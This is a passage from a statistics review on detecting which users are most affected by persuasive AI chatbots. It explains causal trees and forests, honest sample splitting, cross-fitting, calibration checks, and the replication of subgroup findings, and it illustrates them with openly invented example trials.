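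The tree needs pruning for this reason, and also because the score becomes too optimistic as the tree grows. The first splits put users with similar extreme ratings together, so the leaves look less noisy than they would in new data. The analyst divides the training sample into several parts (Athey and Imbens use five), grows a tree on all but one, and scores it on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part to find the extra penalty per leaf that gives the best results, then uses that penalty to prune the full tree. The estimation sample isn't used until the tree is final.

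A split can improve the score even if the effect is the same on both sides. If a trait predicts people's final ratings, splitting on it makes the ratings within each leaf more alike, which shrinks the penalty. In a persuasion trial, people's first ratings would predict their final ones, so a tree that splits on the first rating has not necessarily found a moderator. Adjusting the final ratings for the first ones before growing the tree removes most of this gain in score.

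### A small tree, worked through

Take an invented trial of 2,000 users, with 1,000 in each sample and two candidate moderators, trust in AI and knowledge of the issue. The average effect in the training sample is 5 points. Splitting everyone by trust gives 400 users with an effect of 8 and 600 with an effect of 3, which raises the first term of the score by

0.4 × 8² + 0.6 × 3² − 5² = 6.0

After the charge of 1.15 for the extra leaf, the score improves by 4.85. The other possible splits work the same way:

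| Split | Users | Estimated effects | Rise in first term | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by trust | 400 high, 600 low | 8 and 3 | 6.00 | +4.85 |
| Everyone, by knowledge | 500 low, 500 high | 6.5 and 3.5 | 2.25 | +1.10 |
| High trust, by knowledge | 200 low, 200 high | 11 and 5 | 3.60 | +2.45 |
| Low trust, by knowledge | 300 low, 300 high | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.15 | −1.00 |

The tree splits on trust first. It then splits the high-trust users by knowledge but leaves the low-trust users together. Suppose that pruning keeps all three leaves and that the estimation sample gives these results:

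| Leaf | Effect in training sample | Users in estimation sample | Effect in estimation sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 3 | 610 | 3.4 | 1.5 to 5.3 |
| High trust, high knowledge | 5 | 200 | 5.6 | 2.3 to 8.9 |
| High trust, low knowledge | 11 | 190 | 7.8 | 4.4 to 11.2 |

The estimated effect in the most affected leaf falls from 11 points in the training sample to 7.8 in the estimation sample. A drop like this is typical, because the search selected the leaf partly because chance had raised its estimate. The estimation sample supports the first split, on trust, better than the second, on knowledge. High-trust users moved 3.3 points more than low-trust users (interval 0.2 to 6.3), but the difference between the two high-trust leaves is 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 7.0. An analyst who reported only the training sample would have described people with high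 trust and little knowledge as a distinct and very vulnerable group.

Athey and Imbens write that researchers can report such intervals without concern about multiple testing. The search itself requires no correction, since each interval is valid regardless of how the tree was built, but an analyst who singles out one leaf from many should still correct for the number of leaves.

In their simulations, when causal trees used the same data to choose leaves and estimate effects, 90 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 80 to 85 per cent of the time. With honest trees, they did so 89 or 90 per cent of the time. But the honest trees, which used 500 observations for each job, were less accurate than trees that used all 1,000 for both, which had a mean squared error 7 to 24 per cent lower.

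### From one tree to a forest

A tree that splits trust at 60 gives different estimates to two otherwise identical people who scored 59 and 61. A tree with different splits may fit the data about equally well. Wager and Athey (2017), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, therefore average many trees into a causal forest. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the users and divides it in half. It uses the ratings in one half to choose the splits and the ratings in the other to estimate the leaf effects. To predict the effect for someone with given traits, it finds that person's leaf in every tree and averages the leaf effects.

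The trees are deep and noisy, and in Wager and Athey's experiments a leaf needed only one user from each arm. Averaging the trees reduces the noise and smooths the jumps at the cut points. Because the algorithm draws new halves for each tree, each user's data is used to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

The software first predicts each rating from the user's traits and subtracts that prediction from the rating. *Variable importance for causal forests* (Bénard and Josse, 2023) calls this step local centering. It makes the trees less likely to split on traits that predict opinions but not effects.

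A forest can also produce a confidence interval for each prediction, by measuring how the trees' estimates vary with which users were in their subsamples. Wager and Athey prove that these intervals become accurate as the trial grows, provided that:

- every tree is honest;
- the average rating in each arm changes gradually with people's traits, without jumps;
- both arms contain people with every combination of traits, which random assignment ensures in a large trial;
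- every trait has some chance of being used at each split;
- each split leaves at least a fixed share of the users on either side;
- the subsamples grow at a suitable rate, more slowly than the trial but fast enough for the leaves to become small.

The last condition is demanding when there are many traits. If each split must leave at least a fifth of the users on either side, the proof requires subsamples to grow faster than about n^0.94 with two traits and n^0.99 with ten, where n is the number of users in the trial. The proof also assumes continuous traits, while persuasion trials record many yes/no answers, and it does not establish how many users are enough. An interval for one person's predicted effect in a trial of 2,000 users is therefore an approximation whose accuracy is unknown, whereas the interval for a large leaf of a single honest tree comes from an ordinary comparison of two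 randomised arms.

### Honesty, cross-fitting and holdouts

Researchers use similar terms for three ways of separating data, and a paper that reports an "honest" forest may have used only one of them.

| Method | What the analyst keeps apart | What this provides |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty within a tree | The users who determine a tree's splits and the users who determine its leaf effects | Unbiased leaf effects in that tree |
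| Cross-fitting | Each user and the model that makes predictions for that user | Predictions for everyone that do not depend on their own ratings |
| Final holdout | One set of users and the entire search | A test of one finished rule |

A causal forest may not be honest as a whole even if each of its trees is. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) point out in *Honesty in Causal Forests* that one tree may estimate its effects from the same users who determined another tree's splits. This matters when an analyst ranks users by predicted effect and then compares the two arms within the top fifth. If the forest was trained on those users' ratings, a rating in the chatbot arm that is high by chance can both raise that user's predicted effect and inflate the effect measured in the top fifth.

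Cross-fitting prevents this. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, divide the participants into several parts, called folds. With five folds, the analyst fits the model on four, predicts effects for the people in the fifth, and repeats this until everyone has a prediction from a model fitted without their rating. Tests of whether the predicted differences are real can then use the whole sample.

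The same precaution applies to models that only predict ratings. Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026) explain in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* that if a rating model is trained on a user's outcome, its prediction for that user includes part of the treatment effect. Subtracting these predictions then shrinks the estimated effects towards zero.

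Five folds also produce five models, which may place different users in the top fifth. The combined result measures how well the search procedure finds susceptible users, but it does not test any single explicit rule. A regulator who wants to require warnings for people with high trust and little knowledge needs a test of that exact rule, which a final holdout provides. Xi and colleagues describe a clinical trial design with this kind of holdout, in which researchers develop a predictive model and a threshold on one set of patients, then test the treatment among the patients in a second set who meet the threshold.

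The estimation sample of a single causal tree can serve as a final holdout if the analyst uses it only once. An analyst who dislikes the result, changes the minimum leaf size and tries again on the same sample has made the holdout part of the search.

### Other ways to predict effects

With honest splitting, the analyst can use any method, not just trees, to find subgroups in one half of the data. The main alternatives to causal forests are meta-learners, which break the problem into ordinary prediction tasks, and Bayesian models.

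An S-learner fits a single model of the ratings, with the chatbot as one predictor among many. It then predicts each person's rating with and without the chatbot and takes the difference. This works only if the model captures how the chatbot's effect varies between people, which methods that discard weak predictors may fail to do.

A T-learner fits a separate model in each arm and subtracts their predictions. It relies on both models being accurate, because any difference between their errors looks like a difference in effect. An X-learner starts with the same two models and uses each to fill in the missing outcome for people in the other arm, then models the resulting individual differences. Kuriabov and colleagues note that the X-learner is particularly effective when the arms differ in size.

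Doubly robust methods give each person a number whose average is the treatment effect:

μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + W(Y − μ̂₁(X))/e − (1 − W)(Y − μ̂₀(X))/(1 − e)

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the ratings that the models predict with and without the chatbot, W is 1 for users in the chatbot arm, and e is the probability of assignment to that arm. Suppose the models predict 62 with the chatbot and 55 without it, and a coin toss decided the assignment. A chatbot user who answers 70 gets 7 + 8/0.5 = 23, and a control user who answers 60 gets 7 − 5/0.5 = −3. These numbers are almost useless for judging either individual, but their average within a group is an unbiased estimate of the group's effect, even if both models are poor, as long as the assignment probability is known and the models and the choice of group come from other people's data.

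A Bayesian causal forest is a different kind of model from Wager and Athey's forest. In the version used by Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, it has the form

rating = baseline(X) + W × [τ₀ + τ*(X)] + noise

The baseline and τ* are both sums of many small trees. A prior distribution, which describes how much variation in effects is plausible before seeing the data, pulls τ* towards zero, so the estimated effect is nearly uniform unless the data show that it varies. The model assumes a reasonable prior and normal noise with the same spread for everyone.

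The choice of method can greatly affect the results. Alam and colleagues fitted six models to one survey of 13,059 people, treating smoking as the treatment and self-rated health as the outcome, only to generate realistic test data. The models gave widely different estimates of how much the effect varied, and the Bayesian models found less variation than the others. Kuriabov and colleagues reanalysed an HIV trial in which standard interaction tests detected no differences in effect. Several tree methods still reported subgroups, while the team's own method reported none. Agreement between two or three methods is stronger evidence than a striking result from one, although methods applied to the same data can be misled by the same chance patterns.

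### What splitting costs

The most obvious drawback of honest splitting is a weaker search. Suppose a trial has 2,000 users and records 20 traits, each of which divides them evenly, and only one trait changes the effect, by 3 points. If the analyst searches all 2,000 users and picks the trait with the largest difference in effect, it will be the right one about 72 per cent of the time. With only 1,000 users for the search, this falls to about 44 per cent. The honest estimate is still unbiased when the analyst picks the wrong trait, but it does little to help find vulnerable users.

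Honest splitting also makes estimates in small groups less precise. If a named group makes up 5 per cent of the sample, a trial of 2,000 can reliably detect a difference of 6.9 points or more between that group and everyone else. If the analyst estimates the difference in only half of the sample, it must be at least 9.8 points. Researchers who already suspect that a particular group differs should test it directly and use honest splitting only for groups they could not name in advance.

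Results also depend on how the data are randomly divided. In the example with 20 traits, an analyst who searched each half separately would find the real moderator in both halves in only about one trial in five. Running the search on many random divisions and counting how often each trait appears gives a fairer picture than a single tree. In a colon cancer trial, the method of Kuriabov and colleagues found one borderline trait in only some of its repetitions.

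Hou and Fernández-Loría question whether honesty should be the default for forests. They compared honest forests with forests that reuse data on about 7,000 benchmark datasets, which combined real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. Where effects varied strongly relative to the noise, honest forests needed up to 27 per cent more data to predict individual effects equally well. In the tenth of datasets with the weakest variation, they needed about 7 per cent less. Honest forests make more stable predictions but miss some real differences, and this loss outweighs the added stability when the signal is strong.

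Persuasion trials probably have a relatively weak signal, since most known interactions in psychology are small. Hou and Fernández-Loría also recommend honest forests for confidence intervals and tests, however strong the signal is. They suggest using one forest for prediction and another for inference, which suits an evaluator who wants both a good ranking of users and a defensible estimate. They add that a causal forest may be the wrong tool when the signal is very weak.

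### Correlated traits and importance scores

A forest of 2,000 trees has no single set of splits to read, so researchers often publish a score for how important each trait was. The review *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (2024) found that many papers report these scores or use them to decide where to look for differences, and calls them "just a heuristic". The usual score counts how often the forest splits on a trait, giving more weight to splits near the top of each tree. Correlated traits divide the splits between them, so a small change in the data can reverse their order. The score also ranks some trait first even when the effect is the same for everyone.

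Bénard and Josse propose a measure with a clearer meaning. They remove a trait, refit the forest and calculate how much of the variation in effects the forest can no longer explain. If τ(X) is the conditional effect and V stands for variance, the importance of trait *j* is

(V[τ(X)] − V[E(τ(X) | all traits except *j*)]) / V[τ(X)]

An irrelevant trait scores zero in a large enough sample, but a trait that matters can also score low if other traits are closely correlated with it. Suppose the effect depends only on trust in AI, and the survey also measures how often people follow AI advice, which correlates with trust at 0.9. If both are normally distributed, removing trust loses only 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the variation in the effect, because the second measure predicts the rest. Trust therefore scores 0.19, although it accounts for all the differences between users. Removing both measures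 together gives a score of 1.

Bénard and Josse propose scoring strongly related traits as a group. A group score is often the most the data can support, because a trial may not show which of the related traits a safeguard should target.

### Large errors in small leaves

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove a more basic limitation, in work that they first circulated in 2025. They study the worst error that a tree makes for any combination of traits. For honest trees, they show that for every *b* between 0 and 1 this error exceeds a constant times

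n^(−b/2)

with a probability that does not vanish as the number of users n grows. The worst-case error can therefore shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. The error of an ordinary average shrinks like n^(−1/2), so 100 times as many users make it ten times smaller. With *b* at 0.1, the same increase lowers the bound by only about a fifth.

The cause is the way trees choose splits. When the effect is the same for everyone, one cut looks better than another only by chance. Chance differences are largest near the ends of a scale, where a cut separates a handful of people from everyone else. In a leaf with eight users and a standard deviation of 12, the estimated effect has a standard error of 8.5 points. Honest splitting keeps the estimate unbiased but doesn't make it precise. In simulations by Cattaneo and colleagues with 1,000 users and two traits, errors were largest near the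 edges of the scales and in deeper trees.

The proof assumes independent continuous traits, a constant effect, and leaves that can contain as few as one user. The result is stronger because the trees fail even with a constant effect, which is the easiest case. In the same setting, the error averaged over the whole population stays small because few people fall into the bad leaves.

Despite this result, a large leaf, such as the 610 low-trust users in the worked example, still gives an unbiased estimate of its average effect with a valid interval. It is riskier to look up the predicted effect for a particular kind of person, and riskiest to search a tree for the largest prediction, because the noisiest leaves tend to produce the most extreme predictions. Looking for the most affected users involves this kind of search, so researchers should report the number of users in each arm of a leaf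 beside its estimate.

Setting a minimum leaf size helps. In their simulations, Athey and Imbens required at least 25 users from each arm. In the running example, a leaf of 50 users, 25 from each arm, would have a standard error of 3.4 points. But if the minimum stays at 50 as the trial grows, the error in the smallest leaves can stay that large. Raising the minimum with the size of the trial would solve this, but it might merge a small vulnerable group with its neighbours.

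The theorem is compatible with Wager and Athey's proof about forests, because their proof requires each split to leave at least a fixed share of users on each side, which rules out the tiny leaves. Cattaneo and colleagues object that many forests used in practice do not enforce this condition, so the proof does not cover them. Enforcing it also makes rare groups harder to isolate. If every split must leave at least a fifth of the users on each side, a tree needs at least two splits to separate 5 per cent of users and three to separate 1 per cent, and the first split may not look worthwhile on its own.

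### The case for using everyone's data

Alam and colleagues argue that a suitable Bayesian model makes splitting unnecessary. In Bayesian terms, the analyst uses the data once, to update the prior, and every subgroup estimate summarizes the resulting posterior. Choosing the most extreme subgroup afterwards does not change what the data imply about it. The prior also shrinks extreme estimates, which counteracts the exaggeration that comes from selecting them.

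Their simulations give this argument some support. They searched for subgroups in 1,000 simulated people, then compared Bayesian intervals from the same data with honest intervals from another 500 people. The honest intervals contained the true effect at least 95 per cent of the time but were much wider. The Bayesian intervals generally contained it close to 95 per cent of the time when the model suited the data, and they were usually the narrowest. Intervals from ordinary linear regression that reused the data contained it far less than 95 per cent of the time.

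The weakness is the prior, because 95 per cent Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time only on average over the situations the prior describes. When Alam and colleagues used a nearly flat prior, which treats enormous differences between people as likely, the exaggeration returned and coverage was poor whenever the true differences were small. A prior that allowed too little variation failed when the differences were large. A hierarchical prior, which estimates the amount of variation from the data, worked best and kept its coverage across the range they tested.

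That range did not include every kind of vulnerability. Like the multilevel model, a Bayesian causal forest may shrink away a large effect in a rare group. The model can also be wrong in ways that its intervals do not reflect. An honest estimate in a reasonably large leaf relies on random assignment and low dropout, so a company cannot dispute the finding by objecting to the choice of prior.

The full-sample Bayesian approach is therefore most useful when data are scarce and the aim is to choose which groups to study in a new trial. For a public claim that a newly discovered group is especially vulnerable, honest splitting is the better choice, even though it gives a wider interval. An analyst can also combine the two by searching for subgroups with the Bayesian model in one set of people and estimating the subgroup effects in another, as Alam and colleagues did for their honest comparisons.

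## Checking whether a discovered subgroup is real

Any method that predicts an effect for each user will rank some users highest, even if the chatbot affects everyone equally. *Fisher–Schultz Lecture* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated people and a treatment that does nothing. A random forest trained on half of them still predicted different effects for different people.

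Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a way to check such predictions that works with any prediction method and doesn't assume the predictions are good. The analyst predicts an effect for everyone in an estimation sample, whose outcomes were not used to train the model. The analyst then compares the predicted differences in effect with the real ones, measures the effect in groups sorted by prediction, and describes who is in those groups.

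### The calibration regression

W is again 1 for users in the chatbot arm and 0 for the rest. Let p be the share assigned to the chatbot, and let S be a user's predicted effect, with mean S̄. In the estimation sample, the analyst fits

rating = controls + β₁(W − p) + β₂(W − p)(S − S̄) + noise

The first coefficient, β₁, is the average effect. The second, β₂, is the calibration slope:

β₂ = Cov(true conditional effect, S) / Var(S)

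If the slope is 1 and two groups' predicted effects differ by 10 points, their actual effects also differ by 10 points on average. If the slope is 0.3, the actual difference averages 3 points. A slope of zero means either that the effect doesn't vary with the measured characteristics or that the model failed to capture how it varies, so a slope near zero is weak evidence that the chatbot affects everyone equally.

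Chernozhukov and colleagues show that multiplying the centred prediction by W instead of W − p generally gives the wrong slope. Without other controls, that regression fits a flat line in the control arm and a sloping line in the chatbot arm. The slope then includes any relationship between S and the ratings people would have given without the chatbot. Suppose the model predicts larger effects for opponents of a policy, so that each extra predicted point goes with a rating 0.8 points lower in the control arm. If the true effect rises by 0.8 points for each predicted point, the two relationships cancel out, the estimated slope is zero, and the analyst would discard a good model. Subtracting p from W corrects the slope. In a trial where everyone had the same chance of talking to the chatbot, adding S as a separate control gives the same correct slope.

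Real trials can produce slopes far below 1. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the lecture, analysed a trial of microcredit among 5,551 households in Morocco. The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 across four outcomes and two prediction methods. When two groups of households' predicted effects on borrowing differed by 1,000 dirhams, their real effects differed by about 240 dirhams under one method and 390 under the other.

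### From a predicted 14 points to a measured 8

An invented trial has 4,000 users. The analyst trains a model on 2,000 of them, predicts effects for the other 2,000, and sorts those users into fifths by predicted effect. The standard deviation is again 12 points after adjusting for the first rating, and for simplicity everyone in a fifth has the same predicted effect.

| Fifth, by predicted effect | Predicted effect | Measured effect | 95% interval |
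|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 14 | 8.0 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
| Second | 8 | 6.3 | 3.9 to 8.7 |
| Third | 5 | 4.4 | 2.0 to 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 7.0 |
| Bottom | −4 | 1.7 | −0.7 to 4.1 |
| Everyone | 5 | 5.0 | 3.9 to 6.1 |

Each fifth contains 400 users. The calibration slope is 0.34, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.52, so the model found real differences but made them look about three times too large. The slope also gives a corrected prediction for the top fifth:

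5 + 0.34 × (14 − 5) ≈ 8.1

The sorted groups add information because the slope summarises the whole pattern with a straight line. A chatbot that moved the top fifth by 10.5 points and everyone else by 3.6 would give the same slope.

The researchers can claim that, among the fifth of users their model ranked highest, the chatbot moved people by about 8 points on average (interval 5.6 to 10.4), which was 3.8 points more than it moved everyone else (interval 1.1 to 6.4). They should not present 14 points as the effect in this group, since the interval excludes it. Because 8 points is an average, they can't say that each of these users moved by that much. They also can't say that these are the most affected fifth of all users, because a better model or an unmeasured characteristic might identify a group with a larger effect.

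The raw predictions for the bottom fifth need the same caution, because they showed a backlash that did not happen. The model predicted that the chatbot would push these users 4 points away from its position, but they moved 1.7 points towards it, and the interval excludes −4.

### Describing the most and least affected

Once the sorted groups show a real difference, the analyst can compare the average characteristics of the top and bottom groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues did this with a trial in Haryana, India, comparing 25 villages that received small incentives, text reminders and local "ambassadors" for vaccination with 78 that did not. The package added about 2.8 measles vaccinations per village per month on average. The effect was 13.2 in the top fifth of villages (interval 8.2 to 18.7) and −8.0 in the bottom fifth (interval −13.4 to −2.6). The calibration slope was 1.05, so the predicted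 differences were about the right size.

The most affected villages started with lower vaccination rates. About 13 per cent of their older children had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, compared with 24 per cent in the least affected villages. Only measures of earlier vaccination differed consistently between the two groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that low vaccination may reflect some other difference between the villages, and so may not explain the larger effect. The figures for each fifth also rest on only about five of the 25 treated villages.

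A comparison of characteristics describes the model's ranking, even if that ranking is unrelated to real effects. If a forest splits on age by chance, its top fifth may be much older than its bottom fifth, and the age gap will be highly significant even though age makes no difference to persuasion. Readers could easily mistake that p-value for evidence that older people are more vulnerable. *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* (Wager, 2024) therefore reserves the comparison for predictions that have already passed a check like the calibration regression.

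### Combining many random splits

The result depends on how the data are divided, so Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on different splits. In the Indian application they use 250 splits, each with two thirds of the data for training and one third for estimation. They report the median across splits of the estimate, the lower and upper limits of its interval, and the p-value. They also recommend reporting how much the estimates vary between splits.

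The median estimate across splits is provably at least as close, on average, to any fixed target as the estimate from a single split. Under the paper's weaker set of conditions, the median of the 95 per cent intervals is only guaranteed to cover its target at least 90 per cent of the time. The earlier version of the paper therefore doubled the median p-values. The 2025 version advises against doubling because the undoubled p-values were already conservative in computational experiments.

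Repeating the splits reduces the influence of a lucky split, but it doesn't add participants. If chance made older people in the trial look easier to persuade, many of the splits will show the same pattern. Bi and colleagues caution that a stable subgroup is evidence of reproducibility but does not make the inference valid. The median also combines results from 250 different top fifths, so testing one exact rule still requires a final holdout.

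### Inference from a single division of the data

*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2023) estimates effects in the same kind of sorted groups but calculates the uncertainty differently. Its confidence intervals rely on the random assignment of users to arms and the random sampling of users from a population. They need almost no assumptions about the prediction model, but the average effect must not jump exactly at the cut-off between two groups.

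Cross-fitting divides the data into folds at random, which adds another source of chance variation. Chernozhukov and colleagues handle this by repeating the division many times, whereas Imai and Li include the variation in their variance formula, so an analyst needs to divide the data only once. Imai and Li consider refitting complex models hundreds of times too computationally demanding, but this is less of a problem for a causal forest and a few thousand users than for a very large model. The sampling assumption deserves more attention in persuasion trials that recruit from paid survey panels, because the interval then applies only to people like the panel's members.

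Imai and Li also provide two tests that consider all the groups together. The first checks whether the group effects are all equal. A simple version of it gives a p-value of about 0.004 for the five groups in the invented trial. The second checks whether the effects contradict the predicted order. In the invented trial, the third and fourth fifths are in the wrong order, but by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

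Some apparently natural ways of pooling the folds are invalid. Wager divided 1,000 simulated people into five folds, trained a causal forest on four folds at a time, and compared the effects in the top and bottom halves of the remaining fold. Each fold's outcomes help to train the models that the analyst tests in the other folds, so the five results are not independent. Treating them as independent nearly doubled the false positives:

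| Way of combining five folds | False positives when the treatment does nothing | Real difference detected |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the folds as independent | 9.7% | 83% |
| Take the median p-value | 0.2% | 21% |
| Train only on earlier folds | 5.2% | 66% |

Wager recommends the method in the last row. The analyst trains on the first fold and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. Pooling the results is valid because each model is trained only on folds that come before the one it is tested on.

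In *Reply to: Comments on “Fisher–Schultz Lecture”*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) point out that the median over five folds is not their method. Their method, with 100 repeated splits, detected the same real difference 41 per cent of the time. Using Wager's sequence within each split raised this to 65 per cent, with almost no false positives.

They also simulated a researcher who tries five random seeds and keeps the most favourable result when the treatment has no effect. The average gap between the top and bottom halves was 0.14 standard deviations with Imai and Li's single-split method and 0.03 with medians over 100 splits. If the standard deviation is 12 points, those gaps are about 1.7 and 0.4 points. False positives stayed below 2 per cent with both methods, so the main danger was an exaggerated estimate. Registering a seed prevents this selection, but that seed could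 still produce an unusual split by chance.

### How much the ranking gains

Calibration concerns the size of the predictions, but someone with a limited number of warnings to place mainly needs the right order. Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, measure how good the order is. For each share u of users, taken from the top of the ranking, the analyst calculates

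gain(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect in everyone

In the invented trial, the gain is 3.0 points for the top 20 per cent of users, 2.2 for the top 40 per cent, 1.2 for the top 60 per cent and 0.8 for the top 80 per cent. It has to be zero for the whole population. A campaign that could reach only a fifth of users would gain 3 points per conversation by choosing them with this model instead of at random. Researchers deciding who should see a warning would draw the same kind of curve for a safeguard trial, ranking users by predicted protection.

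The rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of these gains. If every share has equal weight, the measure emphasises the highest-ranked users, which is useful for finding a small vulnerable group. The older Qini coefficient is the area under a curve of total benefit as treatment extends down the ranking. It gives more weight to larger shares, because a gain among 60 per cent of users reaches more people than the same gain among 5 per cent.

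Both measures depend only on the ranking. Doubling every difference between predictions would halve the calibration slope but leave the gains unchanged. A model can therefore be useful for deciding who gets a warning first and still be badly wrong about how much each group would benefit. Imai and Li note that the standard theory for these measures treats the ranking as fixed, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty from training the model.

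### Differences large enough to act on

Most tests in this area only detect whether effects vary. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) tests whether the effect differs at all between people, using flexible models to adjust for many characteristics at once. In a very large trial, such a test could detect a difference of half a point, which would hardly justify treating users differently. In a small trial, it could miss a difference of 6 points. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a global test as a diagnostic and continues the analysis whatever the result, to avoid missing an important moderator because of low power.

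Ashouri and Henderson (2025), in *Evaluating and Testing for Actionable Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, test whether variation in a treatment's effect has practical value. They compare two versions of a model, one that lets the effect vary between people and one that gives everyone the same effect. To fit the second version, they subtract a constant effect from the outcomes of treated people, model the shifted outcomes without using the treatment, and choose the constant that fits best. They then use repeated cross-validation to estimate how much better the first version predicts outcomes in new people. This gives a confidence interval for the improvement and an "h-value", which expresses how confident an analyst can be that the improvement is substantial.

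Better prediction of outcomes is a hard test to pass in persuasion trials. In the invented trial, the corrected predictions have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With arms of equal size, letting the effect vary reduces the variance of the prediction errors by about 1 (a quarter of 2²), from a total of 144. That is less than 1 per cent, even though the chatbot moved the top fifth more than four times as far as the bottom fifth. So a small improvement in prediction doesn't mean a safeguard should ignore the difference.

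A more direct check is to compare the interval for the difference with the smallest difference that matters. If the researchers registered a threshold of 3 points, the estimated 3.8-point difference between the top fifth and everyone else exceeds it, but the interval extends down to 1.1. The evidence shows that the top fifth moved further than other users, but not that the difference is large enough to matter.

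### Differences in size and differences in sign

A treatment can help two groups to different degrees, or it can help one and harm the other. The second case is called a qualitative interaction, in which a group's effect has the opposite sign to the overall effect. Ashouri and Henderson credit Gail and Simon (1985) with tests for it.

A warning that prevents 9 points of persuasion in one group and 1 point in another should probably go to both, unless it is costly or annoying. Showing it only to the first group would save some effort but wouldn't protect anyone from harm. Suppose instead that the warning prevents 5 points of persuasion in 80 per cent of users but adds 3 points in the other 20 per cent. It still prevents 3.4 points on average, but showing it to everyone would harm one user in five. The developer would need to redesign it, withhold it from that group, or justify the harm.

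A significant interaction shows that a safeguard's effect differs between groups, but the effect may still have the same sign in both. Suppose a two-arm trial of 2,000 users finds that a warning prevents 6 points of persuasion among 1,600 users and adds 1 point among the other 400. The difference of 7 points is more than five standard errors from zero. But the confidence interval for the smaller group runs from 3.4 points added to 1.4 points prevented, so the warning may help that group slightly. To establish harm, researchers need evidence that the warning increases persuasion within that group.

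Harm is hard to show in small groups. In a group making up 5 per cent of the 2,000 users, the warning would have to add about 6.7 points of persuasion for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The Indian vaccination trial is unusual in providing evidence of harm, since the whole interval for the bottom fifth was below zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small payments and social pressure may have undermined parents' existing motivation. If the result is right, the government should keep the package out of those villages even if it costs nothing.

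### Replicating the frozen rule

A holdout comes from the same trial as the training data, with the same recruitment, chatbot and topics. It can show that a difference was not just noise in the training sample, but it cannot show whether the difference exists elsewhere. That requires a new trial, in which the researchers fix the model, the questions it uses and the numerical cut-off before they recruit anyone. If the top fifth in the first trial had predicted effects above 11, the rule for the second trial is still "above 11", even if that now covers 12 per cent of users, because taking the new top fifth would test a different group.

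The first replication should keep the chatbot and topic the same and change only the participants. If all three changed at once, researchers could not tell which change caused a failure. If the first replication succeeds, they can vary the chatbot and the topic, preferably by randomising both within one trial. Varying the chatbot is particularly important in persuasion trials because a company may replace its chatbot before the replication is finished. If a rule works only for one model on immigration policy, researchers should limit their claims to that model and policy.

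If the true difference between the top fifth and everyone else is 2.5 points rather than 3.8, a replication needs about 4,500 people instead of 2,000 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A replication may be inconclusive because it is too small or by chance. For example, a second trial of 2,000 might find a difference of 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.6. This is not statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict the first result, since the two estimates differ by 2.8 points with an interval that includes zero (−1.0 to 6.5). If the researchers fixed both analyses in advance, they can average the two estimates, which gives 2.4 points (interval 0.5 to 4.2).

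Testing many frozen rules in a new trial and reporting only the best one would bring back the multiple-testing problem. Bi and colleagues make the same point about conclusions drawn from clustering.

### A checklist for subgroup claims

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Separate data | The same people's outcomes served to find the group and to measure its effect, or the researchers used the holdout more than once |
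| Calibration | The interval for the slope includes zero, or the slope is well below 1 and the headline still uses the raw prediction |
| Sorted groups | There is no interval for the difference between the named group and everyone else, or the group has only a few dozen people in each arm |
| Random splits | The result comes from one unregistered seed, or changes greatly with another |
| Characteristics | The researchers describe who is in the top group without showing that its effect differs, or treat a shared characteristic as the cause |
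| Size | The only evidence is a p-value, or the interval includes differences too small to matter |
| Sign | The claim of harm rests on a significant interaction, while the interval for the group's own effect includes zero |
| Replication | The researchers retrained the model or moved the cut-off in the new sample, or claim that the result holds for chatbots and topics they did not test |

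## What trials show about who is persuaded by AI

Research on older media supports two expectations about how much AI persuasion should vary between people. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that information moves most groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If supporters and opponents of a policy read the same evidence for it, both become somewhat more favourable and the gap between them hardly changes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reached a similar conclusion about political advertisements from 59 experiments, in which the effects were small regardless of who was watching.

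Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter, who study media effects, expect larger differences between people. In their differential susceptibility model (2013), the effect of a medium depends on a person's dispositions, stage of development and social surroundings. If so, a small average effect may reflect a large effect on a few people and almost none on the rest. In the model, these factors also influence which media people choose. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot can't measure that influence.

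Both expectations could be partly right. Coppock's evidence comes mainly from broad groups, such as supporters of different parties. A trial could show that the average views of these groups shift by similar amounts in the same direction, yet miss a highly susceptible 5 per cent within each group.

### Three elections

Lin and colleagues provide the most detailed published evidence on both sides of this question. In each of their three election experiments, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The registered analysis tested whether the chatbot's effect depended on a participant's first rating.

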